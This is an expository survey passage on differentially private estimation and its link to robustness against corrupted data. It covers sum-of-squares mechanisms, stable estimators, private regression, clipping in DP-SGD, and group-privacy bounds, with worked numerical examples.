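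The budget has to be a constraint in the system, not just hold on average. If the program only required n − t switches to be on in expectation, a rule could keep the whole dataset with probability 1 − t/n, and with probability t/n discard everything and put θ′ at the edge of the permitted range. With R = 100 and t equal to 1 per cent of the records, that would move the average θ′ by 1, about fifty times the shift an actual adversary could cause.

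*Efficient Mean Estimation with Pure Differential Privacy via a Sum-of-Squares Exponential Mechanism* (Hopkins, Kamath and Majid, 2021) had used the weaker requirement, which suited the problem of estimating a mean under a covariance bound and gave a score that standard samplers could handle. The algorithm splits the records into roughly d/ε groups and averages each group. It then uses the exponential mechanism to pick a direction in which many group averages lie far from the current guess, and moves the guess that way. The stricter requirement gives better accuracy on normal data but makes sampling harder.

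### What the sampler needs

The general theorem applies to any score with four properties.

- Small sensitivity: changing one record alters the score of any candidate by at most 1.
- Quasi-convexity: for every t, the candidates that score at most t form a convex set.
- Computability: a program can approximate any score to within γ, in time polynomial in n, d, ln(1/γ) and the logarithm of the range.
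- A low-scoring point: the robust algorithm can find a small ball of candidates that all score within 1 of the minimum.

Small sensitivity gives privacy, and the theorem's other conditions are needed only so that the sampler runs in polynomial time. The relaxed score is quasi-convex because a pseudo-expectation that meets a budget of t also meets any larger budget. If two candidates score 5 and 9, both of their pseudo-expectations satisfy the system with t = 9, and so does the average of the two, so the midpoint of the candidates scores at most 9. The score need not be convex, since the midpoint may score more than 7.

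Quasi-convexity is enough because computers can estimate the volume of a convex set and draw nearly uniform points from it, even in many dimensions. The sampler starts from the low-scoring point and estimates, for each t, the volume V_t of the set of candidates that score at most t. It picks a level t with probability proportional to (1 − e^(−ε)) · e^(−εt) · V_t, then draws a point from that set by a random walk. A candidate with score s belongs to every set from level s upwards. Apart from a small correction at the last level, its weights across those levels add up to e^(−εs), which is its weight in the exponential mechanism.

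Because the program computes scores only approximately, a tiny error could add or remove a large region if many candidates scored just above a cut-off. Hopkins and colleagues shift all the cut-offs by one random amount, which makes a large region very unlikely to fall near any of them. Pure privacy also requires each point's probability to be accurate up to a factor near 1, which is stricter than the usual guarantee for random walks. They therefore round the output to a fine grid, on which every point has some minimum probability, and make the chance of a sampling failure much smaller than that minimum.

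The accuracy condition resembles the one for the slow conversion, with the volumes of the actual low-scoring sets in place of balls. If V(η) is the volume of candidates scoring at most ηn, the output scores at most 2ηn with probability at least 1 − β once n is at least a constant times

max over η′ from η to 1 of [ln(V(η′)/V(η)) + ln(1/(βη))]/(εη′).

For approximate privacy, the maximum is again taken only up to a fixed corruption level η\*. The theorem also requires a bound on how fast the volume grows near η\*, for every dataset that has a low-scoring candidate.

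### Sample sizes for normal data

For a normal mean with identity covariance, the pure version achieves error α with

d/α² + d/(αε) + d ln(R)/ε

records, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and the failure probability. The approximate version replaces the last term by ln(1/δ)/ε and needs no range R. Both also tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted records, at the cost of an extra error of about η.

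Hopkins and colleagues compare these sizes with those of earlier polynomial-time methods. Kamath, Jerry Li, Vikrant Singhal and Jonathan Ullman published a method in 2019 that is not robust. Xiyang Liu, Weihao Kong, Sham Kakade and Sewoong Oh published a robust one in 2021. The table gives each method's main privacy term and its value at d = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

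| Method | Privacy | Main privacy term | Records | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath, Li, Singhal and Ullman | Concentrated | d√ln(1/δ)/(αε) | 10,000 | None |
| Liu, Kong, Kakade and Oh | Approximate | d^1.5 ln(1/δ)/(αε) | 316,000 | Near-optimal |
| Hopkins, Kamath and Majid | Pure | d/(α²ε) | 100,000 | Weaker |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Pure | d/(αε) | 10,000 | Near-optimal |

The gap between 316,000 and 10,000 overstates the saving. Estimating the mean without privacy already takes d/α² = 100,000 records, so the totals are 416,000 and 110,000. The method of Hopkins, Kamath and Majid needs about 100,000 in all at ε = 1. It needs more records than the newer method only when ε is small, such as a million against 200,000 at ε = 0.1. The 2019 method already needed as few records as the newer one in this example. The newer algorithm adds pure privacy and robustness with the same main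 privacy term.

At δ = 0.000001, the 2021 robust method's term rises to about 4.4 million because ln(1/δ) multiplies the dimension. In the approximate version of the new method, ln(1/δ)/ε is a separate term that adds only 14 records.

For learning an arbitrary normal distribution, including its covariance, the sample sizes are d²/α² + d²/(αε), plus terms for the range or for δ. In the same example, that is 100 million records without privacy and 10 million more for privacy. The earlier efficient methods with near-optimal robustness had a term of d^3.5 ln(1/δ)/(α³ε), which is 3 × 10^13 even without the logarithm.

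The efficient mean algorithm requires the covariance to be the identity, whereas the slow conversion needs only an upper bound on it. Hopkins and colleagues note that removing this requirement would improve on the best known efficient robust estimators, something researchers have tried hard to do without success.

### Stable estimators

When the covariance Σ is unknown, a data holder could estimate it privately first and then use it to estimate the mean, but publishing a covariance takes many samples. The slow methods of the previous section avoid this step, and in 2023 two groups independently found fast methods that also avoid it. *Fast, Sample-Efficient, Affine-Invariant Private Mean and Covariance Estimation for Subgaussian Distributions* (Brown, Hopkins and Smith, 2023) starts from the second estimator in Brown and colleagues' 2021 paper, which adds normal noise shaped like the sample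 covariance. In units of the data's own spread, the noise has standard deviation of about √d/(εn) in each direction and total length of about d/(εn). Keeping that length below α requires n to be about d/(αε), which is the privacy term.

Such noise hides one record only if changing that record barely changes the estimated mean and covariance. The 2021 method ensured this by replacing the data with the nearest well-behaved dataset, which took exponential time. Brown, Hopkins and Smith replace the search with repeated trimming. They subtract records from each other in pairs, which removes the unknown mean. They then discard every pair whose squared distance, relative to the covariance of the remaining pairs, exceeds a cut-off λ of order d, and repeat until no such pair is left. The result is the unique largest subset without outliers at that cut-off.

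One changed record could still trigger a cascade of deletions. To prevent this, the algorithm repeats the trimming at about 2/ε cut-offs, each e^ε times the previous one, and averages the subsets from the upper half. At ε = 0.1, there are about 20 cut-offs, each 10.5 per cent above the last. If two datasets differ in one record, then apart from that record, the subset from either dataset at one cut-off lies inside the other's subset at the next. The differences between their subsets therefore telescope, and if only about 1/ε records are outliers, the sum over all the cut-offs is about 1/ε records. Averaging over 1/ε subsets reduces this to a constant number of records. The algorithm first runs a private test to check that there are few outliers, and gives no answer if the test fails.

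The method needs about

d/α² + d√ln(1/δ)/(αε) + d ln(1/δ)/ε

records, or 151,000 in the example with δ = 0.000001 and constants ignored. For large d, its running time is close to the time needed to compute a covariance matrix. On clean data the trimming usually removes nothing, so the output is the sample mean plus a little noise. The covariance estimate is useful in its own right. With about d^1.5 records, it gives a private covariance that is accurate in every direction, where earlier polynomial-time methods for unrestricted data needed at least d².

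Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi (2023), in *A Fast Algorithm for Adaptive Private Mean Estimation*, prune pairs in a similar way but add noise to each comparison with the cut-off. To trim the mean, they split the records into small random groups and drop any group that contains two records far apart. Their algorithm takes about nd² time, allows the data to have zero variance in some directions, and extends to distributions with heavier tails.

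In both papers, stability means that changing one record moves the estimate very little, on any dataset that passes the test. Contamination robustness limits how far the estimate moves when a constant fraction of records changes, and a stable estimator can lack it. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records in 1,000 dimensions sit at a single point, a million standard deviations away in direction v. They inflate the variance along v so much that each lies only about 10 standard deviations from the centre under the new covariance. The trimming keeps them all, because their squared distance of 100 is well below the cut-off near 1,000, and the estimated mean moves by 10,000 of the original standard deviations. The estimate is still stable, because the noise has grown with the covariance and changing one more record hardly moves the estimate relative to that noise. Duchi and colleagues state that their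 pruning has no formal robustness guarantee, and that sum-of-squares estimators tolerate a constant corrupted fraction but scale poorly to many dimensions or large datasets.

These methods measure error relative to Σ. For error measured in ordinary distance, *Dimension-Free Private Mean Estimation is Impossible Without the Covariance* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that not knowing Σ makes private estimation harder for any algorithm. When Σ is known, the number of records needed can depend on its effective dimension, the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction, instead of on d. When Σ is unknown and n is below the effective dimension, the best private error can be larger by a factor of √(d/n). When n is above it, the factor can still be √d/n^1.5, even if the effective dimension is at most ln d, but this factor exceeds 1 only when d > n³.

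### Private regression

Linear regression again involves an unknown covariance, and the best robust estimators for it were not sum-of-squares programs. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* solves both problems for normal explanatory variables. It combines the mechanism already described, which measures closeness with the covariance of the modified dataset, with a new robust estimator. The estimator uses the fact that large subsets of normal data have nearly the right moments. Earlier researchers suspected that this fact had no sum-of-squares proof for an unknown dataset X′, so the 2025 paper applies it only to subsets of the actual sample, which the switches select.

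The result is the first polynomial-time algorithm for regression with pure privacy. With noise of variance 1, it brings the excess prediction error down to α² using about

d²/α² + d/(αε) + d ln(R√L)/ε

records, where R bounds the length of the coefficient vector and L bounds the covariance. For approximate privacy, ln(1/δ)/ε replaces the last term. The algorithm tolerates corruption in both the responses and the explanatory variables.

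The 2025 algorithm is "sample-optimal" in a limited sense. The optimality claim for its d² term rests on a hardness result for robust regression, and it applies to private algorithms with an exponentially small chance of failure. In the example, the term d²/α² is 100 million records, while a 2024 method by Gavin Brown and seven co-authors, which gives approximate privacy and is not robust, needs about 111,000 when logarithms are ignored. The 2024 method's formula is d/α² + d√ln(1/δ)/(αε) + d ln²(1/δ)/ε². With δ = 0.000001, the 2025 algorithm needs fewer records only when ε is below about 0.04. A data holder who accepts an occasional failure and trusts the records has no reason to collect the additional records that the d² term requires.

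The d² comes from not knowing the covariance. When the covariance is the identity, efficient robust regression needs only about d/η² records. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives a nearly linear-time algorithm for unknown covariance that uses about d/η⁴ records. The algorithm's error is of order √(ηκ) times the noise level, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the explanatory variables, and it works only if ηκ is below a constant. Methods that use d²/η² records have error of about η ln(1/η), whatever κ is. The new algorithm needs fewer records than these methods only if d exceeds 1/η², which is 10,000 at 1 per cent corruption. Adil and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms need a condition linking η and κ unless they use many more records, and they derive a similar gap for efficient private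 regression.

Other work from 2026 applies the conversion in new settings. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* points out that the theorems of Hopkins and colleagues, which concern a fixed parameter, also hold when the target is a function of the data. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* uses the polynomial-time theorem when each person contributes several records.

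### Implementations and black-box conversions

The papers on the sum-of-squares conversion, the stable estimators and the 2025 regression algorithm contain theorems and proofs but no experiments. The sum-of-squares programs would be far too large to run on the example's 110,000 records in 1,000 dimensions. Their unknowns include a copy of every coordinate of every record, which is 110 million variables. A pseudo-expectation covering only products of two variables would already have about 6 × 10^15 entries. The stable estimators use ordinary matrix operations and look much easier to implement.

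*Adapting to noise tails in private linear regression* (2026) includes simulations with 2,500 to 10,000 records. In one setting with normal noise and ε = 0.3, the private error was 5.4 times the non-private benchmark at 2,500 records and 1.6 times at 10,000.

Nobody has found a conversion that takes an arbitrary fast robust estimator, runs it only as a subroutine, and returns a fast private one with comparable accuracy. Kamath describes the general conversion as inefficient, except for certain sum-of-squares estimators. Even for those, one has to work with the estimator's internal details, design a relaxed score and prove the four properties.

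Subsample-and-aggregate, a much older method by Nissim and colleagues, is fully black-box. It splits the data into about ln(1/δ)/ε groups, runs the estimator on each and combines the answers privately. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, that takes 138 groups, so the method needs 138 times as many records as the estimator alone. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (Brown, Linder and colleagues, 2026) improves on this for statistics that never decrease when a record is added, such as the total squared error of the best-fitting line. Its method runs the estimator on many random subsamples and uses the quantiles of the results, which change only slightly when one record changes. It needs fewer records by a factor of t, but its running time grows as e^O(t). With t near 5, the multiplier falls from 138 to about 28, up to constants, and the running time is still polynomial in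 ln(1/δ)/ε.

They also prove that any private method that is accurate for every such statistic must run the estimator at least e^Ω(t) times to reduce the multiplier by a factor of t. Removing the multiplier requires t = 138, and e^138 is about 10^60. The proof covers estimators with no robustness guarantee, so it does not rule out a fast black-box conversion for estimators that are robust.

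## Clipping and trimming as the robust step in private estimation

To estimate a mean privately, analysts usually find roughly where the data lie, clip or trim extreme records, average, and add noise. The first three steps form a robust estimator, and the noise makes its output private. Analysts rarely use the conversions described so far for this task.

Clipping moves any value outside a chosen window to the nearest end of the window. If the window ends at 5, a record of 1,000 counts as 5. Trimming drops the m lowest and m highest records and averages the rest. Both methods give any one record little influence, but their sensitivities differ.

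Suppose the analyst clips each value to a fixed interval from a to b and averages the results. Replacing one record changes one term by at most b − a, so it moves the average by at most (b − a)/n. This bound holds on every dataset, so adding Laplace noise of scale (b − a)/(εn) gives pure ε-differential privacy without any test of the data.

For trimming, suppose someone replaces the lowest record with a huge one. Every other record drops one place in the sorted order x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎. The record x₍ₘ₊₁₎ falls out of the retained group and x₍ₙ₋ₘ₊₁₎ enters it, so the trimmed mean rises by

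(x₍ₙ₋ₘ₊₁₎ − x₍ₘ₊₁₎)/(n − 2m).

Replacing the highest record with a very low one gives the corresponding change in the opposite direction, and the local sensitivity is the larger of the two changes. It depends on the data, and the global sensitivity is infinite if records are unbounded. Private trimming therefore needs one of the earlier methods for data-dependent sensitivity, such as smooth sensitivity.

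### Finding the window

Clipping the 100,000 draws to the full range from −100 to 100 gives a sensitivity of 0.002 and, at ε = 0.1, noise of scale 0.02, about six times the sampling error of 0.003. (If μ could be close to 100, the range also needs a margin of about 5 at each end.) A window of width 10 reduces the noise to 0.001, but the data holder has to find that window privately. *Finite Sample Differentially Private Confidence Intervals* (Karwa and Vadhan, 2017) does this with a noisy histogram.

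1. Divide the range of μ into bins one standard deviation wide.
2. Count the records in each bin and add Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count. One replaced record changes at most two counts, by 1 each.
3. Find the bin with the largest noisy count and extend a window on both sides of its centre.
4. Clip the records to that window, average them, and add Laplace noise.

The histogram needs very little of the privacy budget. At ε = 0.01, the noise on each count has scale 200, while any bin whose centre is more than 1 from μ holds at least 14,000 fewer records than the fullest bin. The chosen centre is therefore almost certain to be within 1 of μ. A window reaching 5 on each side then cuts off at most about three records, which biases the average by less than 0.00001. With the remaining 0.09 of the budget, the noise added to the average has scale 0.0011.

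Karwa and Vadhan use a wider window because they want it to contain every record. It extends 4√ln(n/β) standard deviations each way. In the example at β = 0.01, that is 16 standard deviations, which makes the noise about as large as the sampling error. They wanted confidence intervals valid at every sample size, and they report that sample sizes in the thousands may need a different approach.

As in the earlier conversions, the range can be infinite under approximate privacy. The algorithm then ignores empty bins and publishes only noisy counts above 2 ln(2/δ)/ε + 1, which is about 2,900 records at ε = 0.01. The fullest bin holds at least 34,000 records, well above this threshold. If the variance is also unknown, Karwa and Vadhan pair up the records, sort the absolute differences within pairs into bins from 2^i to 2^(i+1), and choose the fullest bin. This gives the standard deviation to within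 a factor of 8, which is enough to set the bins for the mean.

### Private trimmed means

Bun and Steinke (2019), in *Average-Case Averages*, make the trimmed mean private with smooth sensitivity. Discarding 10 per cent of the draws at each end leaves 80,000 records, all within 1.28 of the centre, so the local sensitivity is 2.56/80,000, or 0.000032. Each further changed record widens the retained region by only about 0.00006, while the weight on distant datasets falls by 0.3 per cent. The smooth sensitivity therefore equals the local sensitivity, and the noise has scale 0.00064. For the median, smooth sensitivity led to noise of scale 0.054, because a few changes can open a wide gap beside the median.

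As with the median, the method needs a known range, which Bun and Steinke impose by clipping either the records or the final output. The error depends on the range only through its logarithm.

For symmetric data with tails no heavier than a normal's, they prove that the mean squared error is the sample mean's σ²/n plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². For data with only a finite variance, the bound is σ²/n times a factor of order ln(n(b − a)/σ)/ε + 1/ε². Ignoring constants, this bound allows an error of about 0.05 in the running example.

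Part of that loss comes from skewed data. If 5 per cent of the records are 1 and the rest are 0, trimming 10 per cent at each end removes every 1, and the trimmed mean is 0 instead of 0.05. Clipping to [0, 1] would leave the average unchanged.

Bun and Steinke tested the method on normal data with a deliberately loose range of 1,100 standard deviations. At ε = 1, privacy and trimming together doubled the variance with 201 records and increased it by about 10 per cent with 1,001. In these settings trimming added more error than the noise did. They tuned the smoothing parameter before measuring these results. The noise distributions they compared satisfy slightly different versions of differential privacy.

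### The same window against an adversary

In the running example, the pure conversion of the median required it to tolerate 323 replaced records. The table compares how far that many corrupted records can move each estimator on normal data with μ near 0. The adversary replaces the lowest 323 records with very large values.

| Estimator | Noise scale at ε = 0.1 | Shift from 323 corrupted records |
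|---|---|---|
| Mean clipped to a width of 200 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Mean clipped to a width of 10 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Mean with 10 per cent trimmed at each end | 0.00064 | 0.010 |
| Median, by the inverse-sensitivity mechanism | 0.0005 | 0.008 |

With a window of width 10, the privacy noise is already well below the sampling error, so narrowing the window to reduce that noise would help little. The width still matters against an adversary, because each corrupted record can move the clipped mean by up to 10/n. With 323 corrupted records, the mean shifts by at most 0.032. The median moves by only about 2.5/n per corrupted record.

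Hopkins and colleagues list Karwa and Vadhan's estimator as not robust. Its clipping window limits the damage from corrupted records only weakly, because the window widens with n, so the error from a fixed corrupted fraction slowly grows as n increases. The histogram is also vulnerable, because about 22,000 corrupted records can make a distant bin the fullest and move the whole window there.

The gap widens in high dimensions, where the analyst must clip each record to a ball of radius at least √d to contain typical normal records. Kamath gives the error from contamination as η√d, which is 0.32 in the earlier example with 1,000 dimensions and 1 per cent corruption, compared with about 0.02 for the filter. Kamath therefore calls the clipped mean a weakly robust estimator.

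### Choosing the width for heavy-tailed data

Normal data have so few extreme records that a modest window causes almost no bias. If the holder knows only that the variance is at most 1, a narrow window may cut off records that matter to the mean. Suppose the window is μ ± τ. Clipping moves a record by |x − μ| − τ if it lies outside, and this is never more than (x − μ)²/(4τ). The average bias is therefore at most 1/(4τ). The noise has scale 2τ/(εn), so the total error is about

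1/(4τ) + 2τ/(εn).

The sum is smallest at τ = √(εn/8), where it equals √(2/(εn)). In the running example τ is 35 and the total is 0.014, more than four times the sampling error.

The same calculation applies when an adversary corrupts a fraction η of the records, which moves the clipped mean by at most 2τη. Setting τ = √(1/(8η)) balances this shift against the bias and gives a total error of √(2η), the square-root error profile for data with bounded variance. The two results are identical when η = 1/(εn), because the noise scale is the most that 1/ε corrupted records could move the clipped mean.

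This also explains why a window chosen for privacy gives limited protection against corruption. In the example, the window is the right width for 10 corrupted records, but an adversary who corrupts 1,000 can shift the clipped mean by 0.71. The best window against that adversary is μ ± 3.5, which keeps the total error near 0.14 but allows a bias of 0.07 even on clean data. A data holder who wants both privacy and robustness has to decide how much corruption to expect, because ε alone does not determine the width.

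In d dimensions, with covariance at most the identity, Kamath gives the bias as order √d/τ. Normal noise, which gives approximate privacy, adds an error of order τ√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn). Choosing τ to balance the two gives a total error of order √(d/(εn)), up to a factor in ln(1/δ), which is the same rate as the slow conversion. Laplace noise gives pure privacy, but its error is √d times larger for the same τ. The clipped mean then needs about d^1.5 records instead of d for constant error.

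### Clipped gradients

A clipped mean is also one step of gradient descent. With the loss (x − θ)²/2, each record's gradient at θ is θ − x. If the analyst clips every gradient to length at most C, averages them, and takes one step from θ₀ with step size 1, the result is the mean of the records clipped to the interval θ₀ ± C. Repeating the step until θ stops moving gives Huber's estimator with threshold C.

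Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, applies this idea to any model that learns from gradients. The standard version comes from a 2016 paper by Martín Abadi and colleagues. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) describes each step.

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss on each example separately.
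3. Multiply any gradient longer than C by C/‖g‖, which shortens it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add normal noise with standard deviation σC in every coordinate.
5. Divide by the batch size and update the parameters.

Replacing one example changes the clipped sum by at most 2C, whatever the example contains. The noise hides a change of that size. An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over all the steps, and the loss per step is smaller because each example appears in only some batches. Clipping the batch's average gradient instead would not work, since a single extreme example could still determine the average's direction.

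Each update is a clipped mean plus noise, with the clipping window centred on zero. The noise is much harder to overcome than in one dimension. For a model with a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise added at each step has a length of about 1,000C, which the sum of a thousand clipped gradients can reach only if they all point the same way.

### What clipped training minimises

Song, Steinke and colleagues (2020), in *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent*, analyse the effect of gradient clipping on generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. In these models, the loss on an example (x, y) has the form f(xᵀθ), where θ is the parameter vector and f is taken to be convex. The gradient is f′(xᵀθ) times x, so clipping it to length C is the same as limiting f′ to the range ±C/‖x‖. Because f is convex, f′ never decreases,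 and this remains true after the limit is applied. The clipped gradient is therefore the gradient of another convex function, which equals f where its slope is within the limit and continues as a straight line beyond that.

For squared error, this function is Huber's loss, which changes from quadratic to linear where the absolute residual reaches C/‖x‖. As C shrinks, the loss approaches C|y − xᵀθ|/‖x‖. Its sum over the records is, up to the factor C, the objective that Dwork and Lei chose for private regression. Song and colleagues prove that private gradient descent on all the records comes within order C√r/(εn) of the minimum of the clipped objective, ignoring logarithms and the distance to the minimiser. The bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters because r is the rank of the matrix of explanatory variables.

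Clipping gradients to a maximum length C can change the minimum that training converges to. For example, when the task is to estimate the mean of exponentially distributed data with mean 1, training converges to 1 if C is large, to 0.84 if C = 1, and close to the median, 0.69, if C is very small. More data does not remove this bias. Song and colleagues also construct a logistic regression, with gradients of length at most 1, in which any C below 1/4 leaves a constant excess loss however many records there are.

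With three or more classes, clipping can no longer be interpreted as optimizing a Huberized loss. Song and colleagues prove that the clipped gradients of multi-class logistic regression are not the gradients of any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, and they extend the result to neural networks with common activation functions. The scaling factor now depends on the whole gradient, whose direction changes with the parameters. Training with clipped gradients may still reduce the original loss in practice.

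*Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025) proves convergence to a neighbourhood of the solution at any clipping level, without relying on such an objective. The size of the neighbourhood trades off against the clipping level and the convergence speed.

### Choosing the threshold

Like τ, the threshold C causes large bias if it is too small and large noise σC if it is too large. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) adds stability as a third concern, since C also interacts with the learning rate and the architecture. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) extends the analysis of bias and variance to gradient noise so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean.

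Many theoretical papers avoid clipping bias by setting the clipping threshold C so high that clipping almost never happens. *High-Dimensional Private Linear Regression with Optimal Rates* (2025) points out that this adds more noise at every step, and that substantial clipping gave the lowest error in regression experiments Gavin Brown and co-authors published in 2024. The 2025 paper's analysis covers thresholds below the typical gradient length.

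Practitioners have no settled rule. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, report that many papers fix C at 0.1 or 1 for every experiment. Others track a quantile of the gradient lengths during training, or scale every gradient to the same length, which amounts to a tiny C. They derive the C that minimises the squared error of one noisy step. If m gradients exceed C and all point the same way, their formula reduces to

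C = (average length of those m gradients)/(1 + σ²d/m²),

where d is the number of parameters trained. With the gradients held fixed, more noise calls for a smaller C.

Their experiments showed the opposite. They fine-tuned pretrained image models on 87,002 photographs of 397 kinds of scene, tuning the learning rate separately for each setting. The best C was larger under tighter privacy and for a weaker pretrained model. Rehn and colleagues attribute this to changes in the gradients, since a model that is learning poorly has more examples with long gradients, which raises the numerator of the formula. The pattern did not hold when they trained all of a model's parameters, where a large C worked best for both easy and hard tasks.

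Clipping can also be seen as reweighting. With a clipping threshold of C, an example whose gradient has length 10C counts for a tenth of what it otherwise would. Robust estimators likewise give outliers less weight to limit their influence. In a neural network, though, long gradients often come from difficult examples and the classes that contain many of them. Clipping cannot distinguish rare but genuine examples from corrupted ones, so a small C can lower accuracy on those classes.

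Other methods change the shape or position of the window. AdaClip, which *DP-MacAdam* (2026) builds on, subtracts a running estimate of the mean gradient and divides each coordinate by an estimate of its spread before clipping. After adding noise, it reverses both operations. The running estimates serve the same purpose as Karwa and Vadhan's histogram, and they use no extra privacy budget because they come from gradients that are already private. *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) similarly rescales gradients with a matrix computed from earlier private outputs. Its convergence bound has a separate term for clipping bias, averaged over the training steps, so training for longer does not by itself remove that term.

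## Reading robustness to corrupted data off a privacy guarantee

Every conversion so far turns a robust estimator into a private one. The opposite direction needs no new algorithm, because a private estimator already withstands some corrupted records. A short calculation from ε, δ and the failure probability gives a number of corrupted records it is guaranteed to withstand.

### From one record to many

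Suppose an estimator satisfies pure ε-differential privacy and, on clean data, lands further than α from μ with probability β. An adversary then replaces k records. Replacing them one at a time produces a chain of datasets, each a neighbour of the one before. Landing further than α from μ is an output event like any other, so each replacement multiplies its probability by at most e^ε. After k replacements

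Pr[error > α] ≤ e^(kε) · β.

The factor e^(kε) comes from group privacy, and the inequality is the private-to-robust theorem. Asi and colleagues call the theorem folklore and credit the observation to Dwork and Lei. The argument works for each clean sample separately, so the adversary may choose the replacements after seeing every record, but must not know the random numbers the algorithm will draw.

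In the running example, suppose β is 0.000001 and the data holder accepts a 1 per cent chance of failure. Then e^(0.1k) can be as large as 10,000, so k can be as large as 92. The guarantee covers 92 of the 100,000 records, or about 0.09 per cent.

The error bound α must hold with probability 0.999999. For the private median from the inverse-sensitivity mechanism, that bound is about 0.02, while the 99 per cent bound on clean data is about 0.01. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound under corruption. Moving 92 records from one end to the other shifts the median by 0.0023, so the error stays below about 0.012 with 99 per cent probability.

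The theorem is weaker because it uses only ε and β, and some algorithms with those values fail at that point. Suppose an algorithm counts the records above 1,000, adds Laplace noise of scale 10, and prints a billion if the noisy count exceeds 131. Otherwise it runs a good private estimator on a small part of the privacy budget. On clean data it prints a billion about once in a million runs. With 92 corrupted records it does so about once in a hundred runs, and with 200 almost always. So no theorem that uses only ε = 0.1 and β = 0.000001 can guarantee robustness to more than 92 corrupted records.

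### How δ accumulates

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022), in *Privacy Induces Robustness*, extend the theorem to approximate privacy and to any definition of success. For each dataset X, choose a set of good outputs, and suppose the algorithm lands in that set with probability at least 1 − β. After k replacements, the chance that it misses the set chosen for the original X is at most

e^(kε) · (β + kδ).

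It follows that the algorithm tolerates a corrupted fraction of order

min{ln(1/β)/(εn), ln(1/δ)/(εn + ln n)},

with a failure probability that is still a fixed power of β.

In the proof, each replacement multiplies the failure probability by e^ε and then adds δ. Later steps also multiply the δs that earlier steps added, so the total grows as a geometric series. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Between Pure and Approximate Differential Privacy*, state the exact sum:

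e^(kε) · β + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and both β and δ at 0.000001, this bound on the failure probability stays below 1 per cent for up to 68 corrupted records. Making β smaller barely helps, because even at β = 0 the δ term alone passes 1 per cent after 69 records and 100 per cent after 115. Keeping the bound below 1 per cent for 1,000 records would require a δ of about 4 × 10^−47. Georgiev and Hopkins note that researchers usually let δ shrink only as a power of 1/n, so in practice δ limits how many corrupted records the guarantee covers for any estimator that rarely fails on clean data.

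Part of that limit comes from summarising an algorithm by one pair (ε, δ). Suppose one record moves a statistic by at most Δ and the data holder adds normal noise with standard deviation 37Δ, which is enough for (0.1, 0.000001)-privacy. Then k records move the statistic by at most k/37 standard deviations. If β is 0.000001, 89 records raise it to 1 per cent, and if β is 10^−12, it takes 174. Two other definitions of privacy capture this behaviour. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) shows that its parameter ρ for one record becomes k²ρ for k records, which is exact for normal noise. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) replaces the pair with a curve, proves a tight group guarantee for it, and shows that no single pair can express the result. It is therefore better to use the noise distribution directly when it is known.

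### Tolerating a constant fraction

Corruption of a fixed share of the data, say 1 per cent, is much harder to cover. With 100,000 records and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 records, and e^(kε) becomes e^100. For a final failure probability of 1 per cent, β must be at most about 4 × 10^−46. With ten million records and the same ε, the factor is e^10,000. In general, if a share η of the n records is corrupted, β has to be below e^(−εηn), which is exponentially small in n. No simulation can confirm such a small probability, so the bound on β has to be proved.

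The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it r times and take the median of the answers. Georgiev and Hopkins point out that this weakens the privacy guarantee enough to cancel the gain. Suppose each run is 0.1-private and fails 1 per cent of the time. The median of r answers fails with probability at most about 0.2^r, but the r runs together are only 0.1r-private. If k records are replaced, the bound on the failure probability becomes (0.2 · e^(0.1k))^r, which is below 1 only for k up to 16, however large r is. Repetition also cannot correct for an unlucky sample, because every run uses the same records.

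Some private mechanisms reach a tiny β in a single run. The inverse-sensitivity mechanism, for example, gives a distant answer with probability of order e^(−cεn) for some constant c. For the private median, one can therefore choose a larger error bound, find the much smaller β that goes with it, and apply the theorem with these values. The table gives the resulting 99 per cent error bounds for normal data, next to those from analysing the median directly.

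| Corrupted records | Bound from the privacy guarantee | Bound from analysing the median |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

With many corrupted records, the first bound is about twice the second, because the mechanism's weights fall by a factor of e^(ε/2) per record, while group privacy allows a factor of e^ε.

Sampling error limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee. With normal data, a clean sample is misleading by α with probability of about e^(−nα²/2), and no estimator that works for every μ can fail much less often. The theorem multiplies this failure probability by e^(εηn), so it cannot guarantee an error below about √(2εη). At ε = 0.1 and η = 1 per cent that is 0.045, although corruption at that level moves the median by only 0.025. Stronger privacy (smaller ε) lowers this limit, which no longer matters once ε is comparable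 to η.

In higher dimensions, whether a mechanism qualifies depends on how ln(1/β) enters its sample size. A tiny β requires relatively few extra records if ln(1/β) is added to the dimension, but many if it multiplies the dimension. Georgiev and Hopkins cite a 2019 procedure by Mark Bun, Gautam Kamath, Thomas Steinke and Zhiwei Steven Wu, which chooses privately among candidate distributions. For a normal mean in d dimensions, the privacy term in its sample size is about (d + ln(1/β))/(αε). Setting β = e^(−d) only doubles this term, and the theorem then covers about d/ε corrupted records. When the privacy term dominates the sample size, these records are a fraction of order α of the data. The estimator therefore has error α when a fraction α of its data is corrupt, which is the best possible up to a constant.

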